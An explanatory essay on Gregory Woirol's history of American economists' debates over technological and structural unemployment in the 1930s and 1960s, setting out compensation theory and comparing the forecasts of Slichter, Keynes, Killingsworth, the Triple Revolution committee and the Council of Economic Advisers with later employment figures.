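# Gregory Woirol's history of the technological unemployment debates, and how their forecasts turned out

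## What is Woirol's book about, and what does it argue?

Gregory Woirol's *The Technological Unemployment and Structural Unemployment Debates* (1996) is a history of two debates among American economists over whether machines cause lasting joblessness. The first, over "technological unemployment", ran from the late 1920s through the 1930s. The second, over automation and "structural unemployment", ran from the late 1950s through the 1960s. Woirol describes what the economists believed about machines and jobs, what evidence they had, and how they came to agree or stopped arguing. He does not check their forecasts against later employment figures.

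Woirol was a professor of economics at Whittier College in California. The book is 208 pages long, about a quarter of which is notes and bibliography. It opens with an introduction and a six-page chapter on nineteenth-century arguments about machinery. The next five chapters cover the first debate's origin, the disputes over theory, the empirical work of the early 1930s, the empirical debates of the later 1930s, and the outcome. Four more follow the second debate from its origin through its peak years to its end, and a four-page conclusion closes the book. The last chapter on each debate is called "Resolution and Interpretation", where "resolution" means the end of the argument among economists, not a check of their predictions.

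The reviewer for Choice, a magazine for academic librarians, wrote that Woirol "makes a solid contribution to the history of economic thought" and called the survey evenhanded, concise and readable. The reviewer recommended the book for graduate and research collections. Nearly thirty years later, Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment*, still described Woirol's work as the most detailed research on the subject, alongside a book by the historian Amy Sue Bix on the public and political side of the same debates. Woirol later turned partly to that side too, in *The Machine Taxers* (2018), which follows a 1930s grassroots movement to tax labour-saving machinery. The movement won wide popular support but almost none from economists.

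### Technological, structural and cyclical unemployment

Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by technical change. Writers differ on whether it must last, or must raise a whole country's unemployment rate, to count. Displacement is a narrower term for the loss of particular jobs to a machine or new method, whatever happens to total employment.

Structural unemployment is joblessness, usually long-term, that arises because workers' skills or locations no longer match the jobs on offer. Killingsworth (1979) listed as possible causes new technology, the decline of some industries and growth of others, the relocation of industries, permanent changes in what consumers want, and changes in the labour force. Structural unemployment can therefore occur without new technology, for example when a coal seam runs out.

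Cyclical unemployment comes from a general but temporary fall in economic activity. In a recession, people and businesses buy less of almost everything, and employers lay off workers whose skills are still good.

These definitions can overlap in practice. Suppose a steel mill installs new equipment, its orders then collapse in a slump, and the only firms still hiring nearby want electricians. A steelworker who loses a job there fits all three definitions, but is counted only once in the unemployment rate, which doesn't distinguish between causes. In 1942 the economist Hans Neisser warned, in a passage reprinted in EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014), that current unemployment statistics could neither verify nor refute a theory of technological unemployment, because other forces affect employment at the same time. Neisser compared using the statistics to refute such a theory to arguing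 against gravity on the ground that few people are ever seen falling towards the centre of the earth.

### How compensation works, and where it can fail

Optimists argue that technical change creates jobs to replace those it removes, through processes called compensation.

An industry employs 100 workers at a wage of 1, and labour is its only cost. It makes 100 units and sells them at 1 each. A new method then raises output per worker by 25%, so each unit needs 0.8 of a worker. If competition pushes the price down to cost, the price falls 20%, to 0.8. How much more people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% cut in price. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, purchases rise to 100 × 0.8^(−0.5), or about 111.8 units. Making them takes 111.8 × 0.8, or about 89 workers.

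Eleven people have lost their jobs, but customers now spend only about 89 on the industry's goods and have 11 left over. If they spend that 11 on other things, made by other workers at the same wage, it pays for 11 jobs elsewhere.

Where the jobs end up depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of exactly 1, the industry keeps all 100 workers. At 2, it needs 125, and customers pay for the extra 25 by buying less from other industries. In this simple set-up, total employment is the same in every case because total spending is the same.

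Ishii (2018), in *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery*, finds this reasoning nearly complete in an 1821 article by the Scottish economist J. R. McCulloch. McCulloch imagined an invention that let a tenth of the labour make as many cotton goods as before, at a tenth of the price. He argued that the other nine-tenths of the workers would not stay idle, because people would buy far more cotton. Even if they did not, the money they saved "would not be permitted to lie idle", because people would spend it on something else. Karl Marx, who rejected the theory, later named it "compensation theory".

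The chain can break in three places.

Prices may not fall. If firms keep charging 1, customers keep buying 100 units, the industry needs only 80 workers, and 20 people lose their jobs instead of 11. The 20 that used to go to wages becomes profit, and whether it supports any jobs depends on what the owners do with it. VoxEU's *The labour market consequences of technology adoption* attributes much of the disagreement to how prices and demand respond. Believers in technological unemployment expect productivity to grow faster than demand for some years, while their critics expect firms to pass on lower costs and customers to respond quickly. The column cites Woirol alongside McCulloch as a source for the critics' view, which is odd because Choice praised his history as evenhanded.

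Customers may not spend the money they save. If they hoard the 11, and nobody else borrows and spends it, the new jobs do not appear. The 11 people out of work then cut their own purchases, and other businesses lose sales. McCulloch ruled this out by appealing to what economists now call Say's law, after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. It holds that production generates enough income to buy what is produced, so a general surplus of goods cannot last. Without a principle like this, the claim that the money will be spent needs evidence.

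The displaced workers may be unable to do the new jobs. In this case customers do spend the 11 and employers advertise 11 vacancies, but the vacancies are for nurses in one city and the unemployed are miners in another. According to an entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* that Küsters and Schneider quote, this can happen even where demand is elastic enough for an industry's total employment to rise. Much of the argument in the 1960s was about whether this kind of mismatch or too little spending was keeping unemployment up.

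### The machinery question

Economists had debated the same issue in Britain and France early in the nineteenth century, when it was called the machinery question. Say conceded that machines caused real hardship at first but thought it temporary, since new machines spread slowly, people had to build and maintain them, and cheaper goods raised demand. The English economist David Ricardo long agreed. But in a chapter added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he said he had changed his mind and gave a numerical example. A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays workers, who produce £15,000 of food and necessaries a year. The £2,000 difference is profit. One year, half the workers build a machine instead. At the end of that year the capitalist has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth £7,500, takes the usual £2,000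 profit, and has £5,500 left for wages. The capitalist is no poorer, but can now employ well under half as many people. In Ricardo's view, employment depends on the fund available to pay wages, so customers' wish to buy more goods does not save the workers' jobs. He concluded that workers' fear of machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". McCulloch objected to the fall in total output in Ricardo's example because, as Ishii explains, he assumed that competition always brings about the largest output possible. They disagreed less than this suggests, because Ricardo had supposed a machine that arrives suddenly and takes money away from wages, and said that in reality inventions come gradually and mostly absorb new savings. He expected those savings to restore the demand for labour in time, and he opposed discouraging machinery, since capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at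 home.

Scholars still dispute how much unemployment the early machines caused. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, conclude that large-scale unemployment did not occur, though they grant that factories ruined the handloom weavers within about a generation. Benjamin Schneider's work on the destruction of hand-spinning, the subject of Past & Present's *A Historical Episode of Job Destroying Technology*, suggests that it did occur among hand-spinners, a very large group of women workers, although no labour force survey exists to show how many lost their work.

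By the late nineteenth century, living standards were plainly rising, and economists lost interest in how new technology affected employment. Mokyr and colleagues quote Woirol as saying that these effects "ceased to be seen as a relevant problem". Woirol's examples include David Wells, who in 1889 noticed "a feeling of apprehension among the masses" about job opportunities but found little evidence to justify it, and Arthur Hadley, who replied in 1896 that employment had grown conspicuously in the trades where machinery had improved most.

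### What the two American debates had in common

That gap between a worried public and calm economists appeared twice more in the twentieth century. Woirol compares the two debates in his introduction and finds that they followed much the same course.

Public alarm followed a rise in unemployment, and the academic debate came after that. In the 1920s, new statistics also contributed to the alarm. *Sumner Slichter and Emil Lederer* (Katselidis, Vouldis and Michaelides, 2010), which draws partly on a later article by Woirol, emphasizes a group of productivity studies published in mid-1927. These studies, which economists also had, showed output per worker rising while employment fell in some industries.

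Each debate also stayed within the economic theory of its day and made little use of earlier debates. Optimists in the 1930s mostly trusted markets to reabsorb displaced workers through compensation. By the 1960s, mainstream economists trusted markets less and government more, because government could deal with any remaining unemployment by raising aggregate demand, the total spending on goods and services in the economy. Earlier writers were not entirely neglected, however. In a 1942 article, Neisser traced an argument then current in America directly back to McCulloch, and complained that most American textbooks avoided mentioning the problem at all.

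A large federal study appeared towards the end of each debate. Both studies broadly found that long-term technological unemployment was not occurring, but they accepted that innovation displaced many workers in the short run and recommended helping them. The 1966 commission insisted on separating the general level of unemployment from "the displacement of particular workers". Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) excerpts its report.

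Then war brought unemployment down, the Second World War in the first debate and the Vietnam War in the second, and the dispute faded without being settled. In an extract on EconoSpeak, Woirol identifies three periods of consensus among theorists in the first debate. In 1927–29 most held that the purchasing power released by cheaper goods would create new jobs, and from 1933 to 1940 most relied on flexible prices. In the mid-to-late 1940s they agreed, using Keynesian arguments, that nothing in the economic system guaranteed that technologically unemployed workers would automatically find work again.

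So the final theoretical work supported the pessimists, or at least undercut the automatic optimism of the 1920s, but it did little to change the profession's mood. Wartime full employment, and the spread of Keynesian ideas about how to maintain it, had removed the pessimism that drove the debate. By the early 1950s, Woirol writes, professional opinion had returned to "the confident views of the late 1920s". The publisher's description presents the book as a study of how economists establish a consensus, and this episode shows that how they reach one is a separate question from whether they are right. Economists regained their confidence because people had jobs, even though that outcome was not assured under their own theory.

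## What was predicted in the 1920s and 1930s, and what happened?

American factories employed fewer people in 1929 than in 1919, though they made far more goods. A statement from organised labour, printed in the congressional hearing *Unemployment in the United States*, put the rise in output at 42% and the fall in factory wage earners at 7%, or 585,000 people. Between 1899 and 1909, output had risen 59% and employment 40%. Output per worker grew 11% in the twenty years to 1919 and 53% in the next ten.

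Nobody could say where the 585,000 workers had gone. The New Republic's *Victims of the Machine* (1927) ruled out railways, mines and farms, where employment was also shrinking, and doubted that shops or building sites had taken many. It also complained that the country had no reliable unemployment figures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report of the Advisory Committee on Employment Statistics* (1931), federal employment statistics covered only manufacturing and railways until 1928, and still left out construction and many services in 1931. The statistics therefore covered the industries that were shedding workers but missed many of the places that might have hired them.

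The alarm grew anyway. On 26 February 1928, the New York Times ran the headline "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands". Unemployment was 4.2% at the time, according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*.

### Slichter, Keynes and the Technocrats

The economist Sumner Slichter, then at Cornell University, wrote about "technological" unemployment in the New Republic of 8 February 1928, the earliest use of the term that Küsters and Schneider could find. Many writers credit the term to John Maynard Keynes, who used it two years later. In November 1928, *Man vs. Machine* (Ebert 1928), an article in the magazine Labor Age, treated it as a phrase coined for new conditions.

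Slichter predicted that technological unemployment "will be with us permanently". He thought machines had always put some people out of work, but violent booms and slumps had hidden it. Business cycles now seemed to be under better control, so he expected the remaining unemployment to be technological. He did not estimate its size, and his position shifted. According to Katselidis and colleagues, he called unemployment "primarily a price phenomenon" in a 1929 article, then blamed labour-saving inventions again in a 1932 article.

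Keynes, the leading British economist of the time, thought in 1930 that people were finding ways to save labour faster than they were finding new uses for it. He called this "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He also imagined that in a hundred years people might need to work only about 15 hours a week. Küsters and Schneider complain that later writers often conflate these two ideas. Keynes saw the unemployment of 1930 as a problem of adjustment, and the short working week of 2030 as a result of getting rich.

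The Technocrats, a movement led by the engineer Howard Scott, became famous in the winter of 1932–33. They held that modern machinery had outgrown an economy run by prices and profits, and that engineers should run the economy instead. Ebert (1933), in *Techno-Crazy That's Capitalism*, reports Scott's view that capitalists were incompetent and ignorant of the physical laws of modern technology. As Ebert reports it, this view explains the crisis but gives no unemployment rate or date to check. Similar explanations were common that winter. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress* describes opponents of Say's law, some of whom blamed the Depression wholly or chiefly on technology. A typical piece of evidence was a Chicago machine that made 40,000 bricks an hour, when one man had needed eight hours to make 450.

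### The three periods of consensus

Most academic economists disagreed, but their reasons changed. In 1927–29, the first of Woirol's periods, they argued from purchasing power, as McCulloch had in his compensation argument. Paul Douglas of the University of Chicago took this argument furthest. According to a memorandum by the economist Ewan Clague for the Bureau of Labor Statistics report, Douglas insisted in 1930 that strictly speaking there was no such thing as technological unemployment, because other employers were hiring at the same moment that jobs disappeared.

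Slichter objected in 1932 that nothing makes the number of new jobs equal the number lost, and that the new jobs may need different people. Hans Neisser's objection, in the 1942 article that EconoSpeak reprints in part, was more fundamental. He drew on John Stuart Mill's saying that "demand for commodities is not demand for labor." Customers can spend every dollar they save and still employ fewer people if what they buy takes little labour to make. In the earlier example, the 11 that customers saved paid for 11 jobs because wages were the only cost. If wages are only half the cost of the other goods, the same 11 pays directly for five or six jobs. Any further jobs depend on what the owners of the machines do with the other half.

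From 1933 to 1940, economists' usual argument relied on price flexibility. With so many people out of work, it was hard to maintain that spending would adjust on its own. Economists argued instead that employers would hire everyone at some level of wages and prices, so lasting unemployment meant something was preventing wages or prices from adjusting. Slichter had described the mechanism in 1932. Inventions make machines cheaper, and unless wages fall too, labour becomes relatively expensive and employers look for more ways to do without it. But he considered wages "a sluggish price", saw no practical way of cutting them across the economy, and preferred slight inflation.

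Emil Lederer, an economist who had fled Germany for New York, doubted in 1938 that lower wages would put the unemployed back to work. Firms had idle equipment, so an extra worker would already have produced enough to justify the going wage. They held back from hiring partly because they were unsure they could sell the output. He told colleagues who called the unemployment temporary that "Human life itself is also temporary" (quoted in Katselidis et al.).

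Neisser thought the price flexibility argument was much better than the purchasing power argument, mainly because its claim was narrower. It rules out technological unemployment only in long-run equilibrium, when every price has adjusted and every firm has reached the right size with the right equipment. A factory can take decades to wear out, and new inventions arrive in the meantime. The theory is consistent with unemployment before equilibrium is reached, and Neisser doubted that it gave a clear answer even for equilibrium itself. Still, his own preliminary research had convinced him that popular opinion "vastly exaggerates" how much unemployment was technological.

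By the mid-to-late 1940s, Neisser, Oskar Lange, Everett Hagen and others had produced the Keynesian consensus that nothing guarantees displaced workers will find new jobs. On Keynesian reasoning, a general wage cut lowers employers' costs but also lowers what workers can spend, and savings do not automatically become investment. Whether displaced workers find jobs therefore depends on total spending. Because a government could raise that spending, the consensus was not a forecast of mass unemployment.

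### Public opinion and the machine tax

Few people outside the profession shared the economists' confidence. Alexopoulos and Cohen (2009), in *The Media is the Measure*, counted 13 New York Times articles that used the phrase "technological unemployment" in the 1920s, 355 in the 1930s and 63 in the 1940s.

In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt told reporters that, because of mechanisation, only about 80% of the unemployed would get jobs if production returned at once to its 1929 level. Henry Wallace, his Secretary of Agriculture, wrote in 1937 that many of the unemployed "may never get jobs again". Scientists felt obliged to answer such worries, and in December 1938 Karl Compton, the president of MIT, published an essay on the "Bogey of Technological Unemployment". About 20% of Americans were out of work that year, according to *People are worried that AI will take everyone’s jobs* (2024).

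Some opponents of machinery wanted to tax it. Woirol traces their proposals from conversations among friends and letters in local newspapers up to federal policy. The proposals faded quickly after 1940. He attributes their failure to the rise of Keynesian analysis, repeated accusations that supporters of the tax were against progress, and the supporters' vagueness about how it would work.

Yet restrictions on machines became part of federal policy. Roosevelt's National Recovery Administration oversaw codes of conduct for whole industries, and Alexopoulos and Cohen report from 1934 newspapers that 36 of 280 codes limited new machinery or extra capacity. The Supreme Court struck down the underlying law in 1935.

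Some economists thought displaced workers should not have to bear the cost themselves. Slichter wanted every employer to pay a "dismissal wage" to each worker it permanently laid off. He argued that firms were introducing machines too fast because they collected the savings while the rest of the community paid for the unemployment. A tax on machines would have addressed the same problem, but Slichter's charge would have applied only to layoffs, so a firm that installed a machine and found its workers other jobs would owe nothing.

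### Evidence on displaced workers

While theorists argued about whether displaced workers would find new jobs, a few researchers surveyed the workers themselves. In 1928, during an economic boom, Isador Lubin of the Brookings Institution studied 754 people laid off by factories in Baltimore, Worcester and Chicago because of technical improvements. According to labour's summary in *Unemployment in the United States*, only 11.5% of those who found work did so within a month. Over 60% had been out of work for more than three months and 32% for at least six. Nearly half of the men who found jobs took lower pay, and few men over 45 found work. Trained clothing cutters were working as petrol station attendants and watchmen. Only 15% of the whole group had moved into the growing industries, such as garages, hotels and barber shops, that were supposed to absorb them.

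Robert Myers of the University of Chicago followed more than 500 skilled cutters who lost their jobs in the Chicago clothing industry between 1922 and 1926. Clague and his Yale colleague Walter Couper studied some 1,200 rubber workers after two Connecticut factories closed in 1929, and later expanded the work with E. Wight Bakke into *After the shutdown* (1934). They reached 92% of the workers in New Haven but only about half in Hartford, and Clague warned that the missing half might have fared very differently. He also acknowledged that such cases might not be typical. The three studies covered roughly 2,500 people, while the April 1930 census implied at least 3 million unemployed.

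Still, the surveys were evidence against the claim that there could be no technological unemployment "in the long run". Clague argued that if machines keep displacing people, and each is out of work for about six months, a substantial number will always be unemployed. For example, if 2% of workers lose their jobs to machines each year and take six months to find others, 1% of the workforce is technologically unemployed at any moment. So Slichter could be right that the problem was permanent even if Douglas was right that each spell was temporary.

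The main federal inquiry was the National Research Project, directed by David Weintraub. Harry Hopkins, the head of the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the government's job-creation agency, sponsored it in 1935. The officials behind it believed that machines were causing the unemployment, and its researchers did find machines displacing workers in individual firms. But according to Alexopoulos and Cohen, the researchers cautioned against projecting those losses onto the whole economy, because studies of single firms miss the jobs in building and repairing the machines.

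The project was still publishing reports in 1940, as interest in the debate was fading. One of them, WPA (1940), shows how hard it was to separate the causes of unemployment. In Brazil, Indiana, more than a third of employable people were out of work in 1936. The clay-products plants, once the town's largest employer, had cut their workforce from 1,565 in 1929 to 162 in 1933. But job opportunities in the town had been declining since long before the slump.

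The researcher Meredith Givens estimated that mechanisation accounted for at most 10 to 15% of national unemployment, and blamed the rest on "idle machines rather than the busy machines", according to extracts from Amy Sue Bix's history on Econlib. About 15 million people were out of work in March 1933, so on Givens's estimate mechanisation would account for at most 1.5 to 2.3 million of them.

### How the forecasts turned out

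The economist Stanley Lebergott later estimated that unemployment was 3.2% in 1929, 24.9% in 1933, 14.3% in 1937 and 1.2% in 1944. He counted people on government work relief as unemployed, so his figures for the later 1930s are somewhat high.

Slichter was wrong if he meant that machines would leave a large part of the workforce permanently unemployed, since unemployment was low in 1944. If he meant only that some people would always be between jobs, he was right, but hardly anyone would have disagreed. His reasoning held up less well than his conclusion, because he expected technological unemployment to become more noticeable as the business cycle came under control, and the worst slump in American history began the next year.

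Keynes was right that technological unemployment was a temporary phase, though he had not said how long it would last. He also predicted a 15-hour week by 2030, but working hours have fallen much less than he expected. Douglas can claim that displaced workers were reabsorbed somewhere, but for some this may have come late in their working lives, since a man who lost his job at 45 in 1930 was 59 by 1944.

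Roosevelt's remark comes closest here to a measurable forecast. Production regained its 1929 level by 1937, but unemployment was still far above its 1929 rate, partly because the workforce had grown. He was, if anything, too hopeful about the 80%. Wallace's fear that many would never work again looks mistaken for most of them, since so few people were unemployed by 1944.

None of this isolates the effect of machines, because the slump would have put millions of people out of work even with no new equipment. The slump also hid the job losses that machines did cause. Clague explained that a growing firm keeps the workers its new machines have made unnecessary, then lays them off when business declines, so the layoffs look wholly cyclical. In other cases, he said, the layoffs happen at an old-fashioned competitor that goes bankrupt. He thought it would be "foolhardy" even to begin a study of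 technological unemployment in the conditions of early 1931.

The war was also a poor test. The government bought on an enormous scale, and by 1944 the armed forces had taken more than 11 million people. Employers hired the unemployed of the 1930s once there was enough work to do, which refutes the idea that modern industry had no use for them. But it doesn't confirm the claim made by Douglas and the believers in flexible prices that private spending would have created those jobs in peacetime.

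### Later research on the 1930s

Economists have since tried to isolate the effect statistically. Miguel Morin, whose work VoxEU published in 2016, studied how cheaper electricity affected concrete plants. Concrete is heavy and sets quickly, so the plants had to stay near their customers and could not move to get cheaper power. Electricity prices fell faster in states that generated it from coal, because coal technology was still improving while hydroelectric power was already efficient. Morin used each state's reliance on coal to predict how far its prices would fall, which helped him separate the effect of cheap power from that of changing demand for concrete.

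Where electricity became cheaper, concrete plants used more electric machinery and output per worker rose. Total output did not rise significantly, and employment fell. Cheaper power explained 15% of the plants' job losses, and the effect was larger in counties where the Depression was worse. The plants cut their prices, but customers did not buy enough extra concrete to keep the workers on. In the car industry, customers bought enough extra cars for employment to rise. Between 1923 and 1939, according to union figures in the Econlib extracts, productivity rose 134%, output 212% and employment 30%.

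Morin could not tell whether people who saved money on concrete created jobs by spending it elsewhere. Alexopoulos and Cohen studied the whole economy from 1909 to 1949. They measured new technology by using Library of Congress records to count the technical books published each year, because they reasoned that publishers bring out manuals when a product reaches the market. They then estimated how employment moved after an unexpected jump in the count, allowing for its recent level and long-term trend, and assuming that new technology takes a year to have any effect.

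They found no evidence that new technology significantly reduced employment. Employment rose and unemployment fell after advances in electrical and automotive technology. Manufacturing machinery had no clear effect on total employment, perhaps because it created about as many jobs as it destroyed.

The two findings are compatible, since Morin's concerns a single industry. But Alexopoulos and Cohen's result is an average over four decades. It barely changed when they left out 1934–39, so those years did not drive it. Machines could still have harmed workers in those years, when spending was weak and a displaced worker had few other jobs to go to.

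## What was predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, and what happened?

American unemployment stayed low for some years after the Second World War and was 2.9% in 1953, as the Korean War ended. But each later recovery left more people out of work than the one before. Unemployment was 4.3% in 1957 and 5.0% in June 1959. Then a recession drove it to 7.1% by May 1961, according to Conversable Economist.

The recession explained the 7.1% unemployment rate, but not why unemployment was rising even in good years. Many people blamed automation. "The Automation Jobless", a February 1961 article in Time magazine, said that nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the recession. It also reported fears that new industries had little work for unskilled people, and that machines were starting to take the office jobs that had so far made up for lost factory jobs. That May, in the speech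 that proposed a moon landing, President Kennedy asked Congress to retrain several hundred thousand workers. In a 1963 resolution, senators who wanted a commission on automation called the readjustment of displaced workers "a major problem facing the Nation". The resolution is reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964).

Three forecasts from these years can be compared with what followed. A group of writers, scientists and activists expected machines to make most labour unnecessary. The labour economist Charles Killingsworth expected shortages of educated workers to cause inflation before unemployment fell to 4%. The President's Council of Economic Advisers expected a tax cut to reduce unemployment to 4%.

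### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its term for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the writer Michael Harrington and the student activist Tom Hayden. A few were economists, including Robert Heilbroner and Gunnar Myrdal, though Myrdal signed with reservations.

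The signers argued that cybernated industry could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. But most people can buy goods only if they have wages, so each job lost to a machine would put other jobs at risk. They thought this had already begun. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year in 1961–63, faster than the postwar average. They credited private industry's own efforts with only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962. They also estimated that 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count of the unemployed, which left out many who had stopped looking.

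They expected output per hour to rise even faster. They also expected private employers to create no significant number of jobs "in coming years" if computers spread through the service industries, and saw no prospect of Black unemployment falling substantially. Because they believed "the traditional link between jobs and incomes is being broken", they wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right. For the transition, they proposed public works, cheap housing and training for 100,000 more teachers a year. Two signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought these measures belonged to the old economy, because machines would fill the new jobs as well.

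The sociologist Daniel Bell replied in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He denied that automation was a radical break with earlier mechanization, and thought nobody could prove that technical change was speeding up. Output per hour had grown 2% a year between 1909 and 1947 and 3% a year since the war, but the biggest gains were in farming, where surplus workers had left for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing, output per hour had grown only 2.5% a year since the war. The committee's three years of data, which followed a recession, were too few to establish a recent change, though Bell's long averages could have hidden one.

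Bell also cited a survey of ten federal agencies with 1,325,000 employees. Over three years, computers had displaced 1,628 of them, and no more than 2% of those had lost their jobs. Bell explained that the government could find them other work because it was growing. He thought unemployment was high because the whole economy had not grown enough. It needed to grow about 4.5% a year to absorb both rising productivity and new workers, and had done so in only three of the previous eight years.

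### Killingsworth's twist

Killingsworth, who taught at Michigan State University, was a leading structuralist, one of the economists who held that changes in the kinds of labour employers wanted were an important cause of high unemployment. He argued that technology and other changes had "twisted" demand, so that farms needed far fewer workers while schools, hospitals and research laboratories needed many more. He did not think that work was disappearing, but he thought workers were adapting too slowly. His evidence was that unemployment had risen among less-educated workers while it fell among the better educated.

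Killingsworth accepted that weak spending was part of the problem, but he doubted that more spending would mainly help the unskilled. If a boom creates vacancies for both engineers and labourers, employers run out of engineers first and bid up their pay, and prices rise while many labourers are still out of work. He thought the economy would probably reach such bottlenecks before unemployment fell to 4%.

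William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve, had made a similar argument in 1961. According to TIME's *The Economy*, he warned that trying to cure structural unemployment with a massive stimulus would cause inflation. Bell noticed that the structural argument appealed both to conservatives, who disliked deficits, and to people on the left, who thought the economic system needed drastic change.

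### The Council's case for a tax cut

The Council of Economic Advisers, chaired by Walter Heller, agreed that economic change put people out of work, but saw no evidence that structural unemployment had grown since the war. It blamed "fiscal drag", which it believed had repeatedly stopped recoveries before they reached full employment. In a recovery, incomes rise and push people into higher tax brackets, so tax revenue grows faster than government spending. A government that had been collecting and spending 100 might then collect 108 but spend only 103, taking 5 more out of the economy than it put back.

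The remedy was a large tax cut, in line with the Keynesian consensus of the 1940s. Heller made the case to senators in October 1963, in *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower* (1963). According to Killingsworth, Heller told them that a tax cut alone would reduce unemployment to an interim target of 4%, and that structural problems would not prevent this. If some skills became scarce, employers would train people, and workers would have more reason to get an education. The Council also predicted that the groups and places with the highest unemployment would benefit most.

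The Council supported retraining, but thought it could achieve little while there were too few jobs. The proposed tax cut was worth $13 billion, about a hundred times the annual budget of the main retraining programme.

Arthur Burns, who had been President Eisenhower's chief economic adviser, expected a good recovery to bring unemployment down to 4% within 15 to 18 months, while Heller thought this would need government stimulus, according to TIME's *State of Business*. Unemployment was still 5.4% three years after the recession ended. Johnson signed the tax cut on 26 February 1964. The main changes, according to the Tax Foundation's *Happy Birthday Kennedy Tax Cuts*, were cuts in the top income tax rate from 91% to 70% and in the corporate rate from 52% to 48%.

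### The 1961 staff study

The Council's favourite evidence against the structuralists was a 1961 study for Congress's Joint Economic Committee, written mainly by Edward Kalachek. He reasoned that if structural change had raised unemployment since mid-1957, the increase would be concentrated among blue-collar workers and in goods-producing industries. He used the 1948–57 pattern to calculate an "expected" unemployment rate for each group in 1960, and a later version did the same for 1962. Most of the groups he considered vulnerable to technology had lower unemployment than expected. Unemployment among blue-collar workers as a whole had risen, but by less than the earlier pattern implied.

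Economists cited the result widely, but Killingsworth complained that it refuted a claim nobody had made. Kalachek had defined the structural view as holding that unemployment stayed high after mid-1957 even though there were enough demand and jobs. Killingsworth called this version a "hoax", saying that no structuralist had claimed that demand was adequate in those years or that structural unemployment had surged in 1957.

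The complaint is largely fair. The study is evidence against the popular fear that automation was hurting factory workers in particular. But Killingsworth's twist was about education, and blue-collar jobs ranged from labouring to highly skilled trades. He also believed the twist had been developing since the war. If so, it had already affected the 1948–57 figures, and using those years as the baseline could easily hide it.

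### The federal commission

Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in August 1964. Its fourteen members included Bell, the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and, later, Thomas Watson of IBM. The commission presented its findings in *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966.

The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and that total demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long. It expected output per hour to grow 2.8% a year and the workforce 1.9%, while working hours slowly fell. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year just to stop unemployment rising. The members admitted that the American economy had seldom, if ever, grown faster than 3.5% a year for long, so their confidence about jobs depended on the government achieving unusually fast growth.

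They answered the structuralists by comparing the labour market to a queue. Employers hire from the front, where the educated workers usually stand, and hire from further back when they need more people. More schooling can move someone forward, but on this view it does not change how many people employers hire.

The commission published a Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that 88.7 million people would have jobs in 1975, 18.3 million more than in 1964, and that the number of unskilled labourers outside farming and mining would stay about the same. The projection assumed 3% unemployment rather than forecasting it. The commission's members wanted policy to bring the rate to 3.5% or below by the beginning of 1967.

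The commission's proposals were bolder than its diagnosis. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with about $2 billion for 500,000 public service jobs. It also recommended fourteen years of free public education, a national computerized system for matching people to jobs, and help for families leaving declining areas. It asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance. The commission wanted a minimum family income mainly for people who could not work or earned too little, whereas the Triple Revolution committee wanted a guaranteed income because it thought jobs were vanishing.

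The economist Wassily Leontief, reviewing the report in The New York Review of Books in December 1966, admired its proposals but not its analysis. He imagined a 1907 commission on the employment of horses, which would have found that employment had always grown and projected more growth. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and no amount of deficit spending could have saved the horses' jobs. Leontief accepted that a democracy would not let this happen to people. But he thought that if machines could do more and more work at lower cost, the important question would be how to divide income between workers and the owners of the machines, which the commission had avoided. His argument shows that "jobs, not work" is not a law of economics, though it gives no reason to expect it to stop being true within the ten years the commission was asked to consider.

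### How the forecasts turned out

Unemployment fell from 5.4% in early 1964 to 4.1% at the end of 1965 and 3.3% in early 1969.

The Triple Revolution committee was wrong about the years that followed. Private employers added more than ten million jobs between 1964 and 1975, and wages remained most families' main income. Unemployment among non-white workers fell from 9.8% in 1964 to about 6.4% in 1969. The committee set no date but insisted that it was not describing a society three or four generations away.

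The Council's forecast did much better. Unemployment came within a tenth of a percentage point of the Council's target less than two years after the tax cut, sooner than the Council had predicted. The Council also seems to have been right about who would benefit. The commission reported that in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates.

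This counts against Killingsworth's doubt that a boom would help the less educated most. He replied that the number of less-educated men with jobs fell between 1965 and 1969, despite the boom. But part of that fall would have happened anyway, because the number of such workers was shrinking. Workers with no more than eight years of schooling made up 38% of the adult workforce in 1952 and 23% in 1965, as better-educated young workers replaced older ones.

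Killingsworth's warning about inflation was more accurate, but his timing was off. In April 1965, with unemployment at 4.7%, Senator Joseph Clark opened a hearing, published as the U.S. Congress's *1965 Manpower Report of the President* (1965), by praising the previous year's growth "without inflation". Consumer prices rose by less than 2% in both 1964 and 1965, about 3% in 1966, and more than 5% in 1969. Inflation therefore picked up only once unemployment was around 4% or lower. Leontief observed that by December 1966 many new wage contracts far exceeded the government's guideline of 3.2%. The later inflation doesn't show that a shortage of educated workers was the cause, since too much spending can raise prices whatever skills people have.

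### Killingsworth's estimate of what the tax cut did

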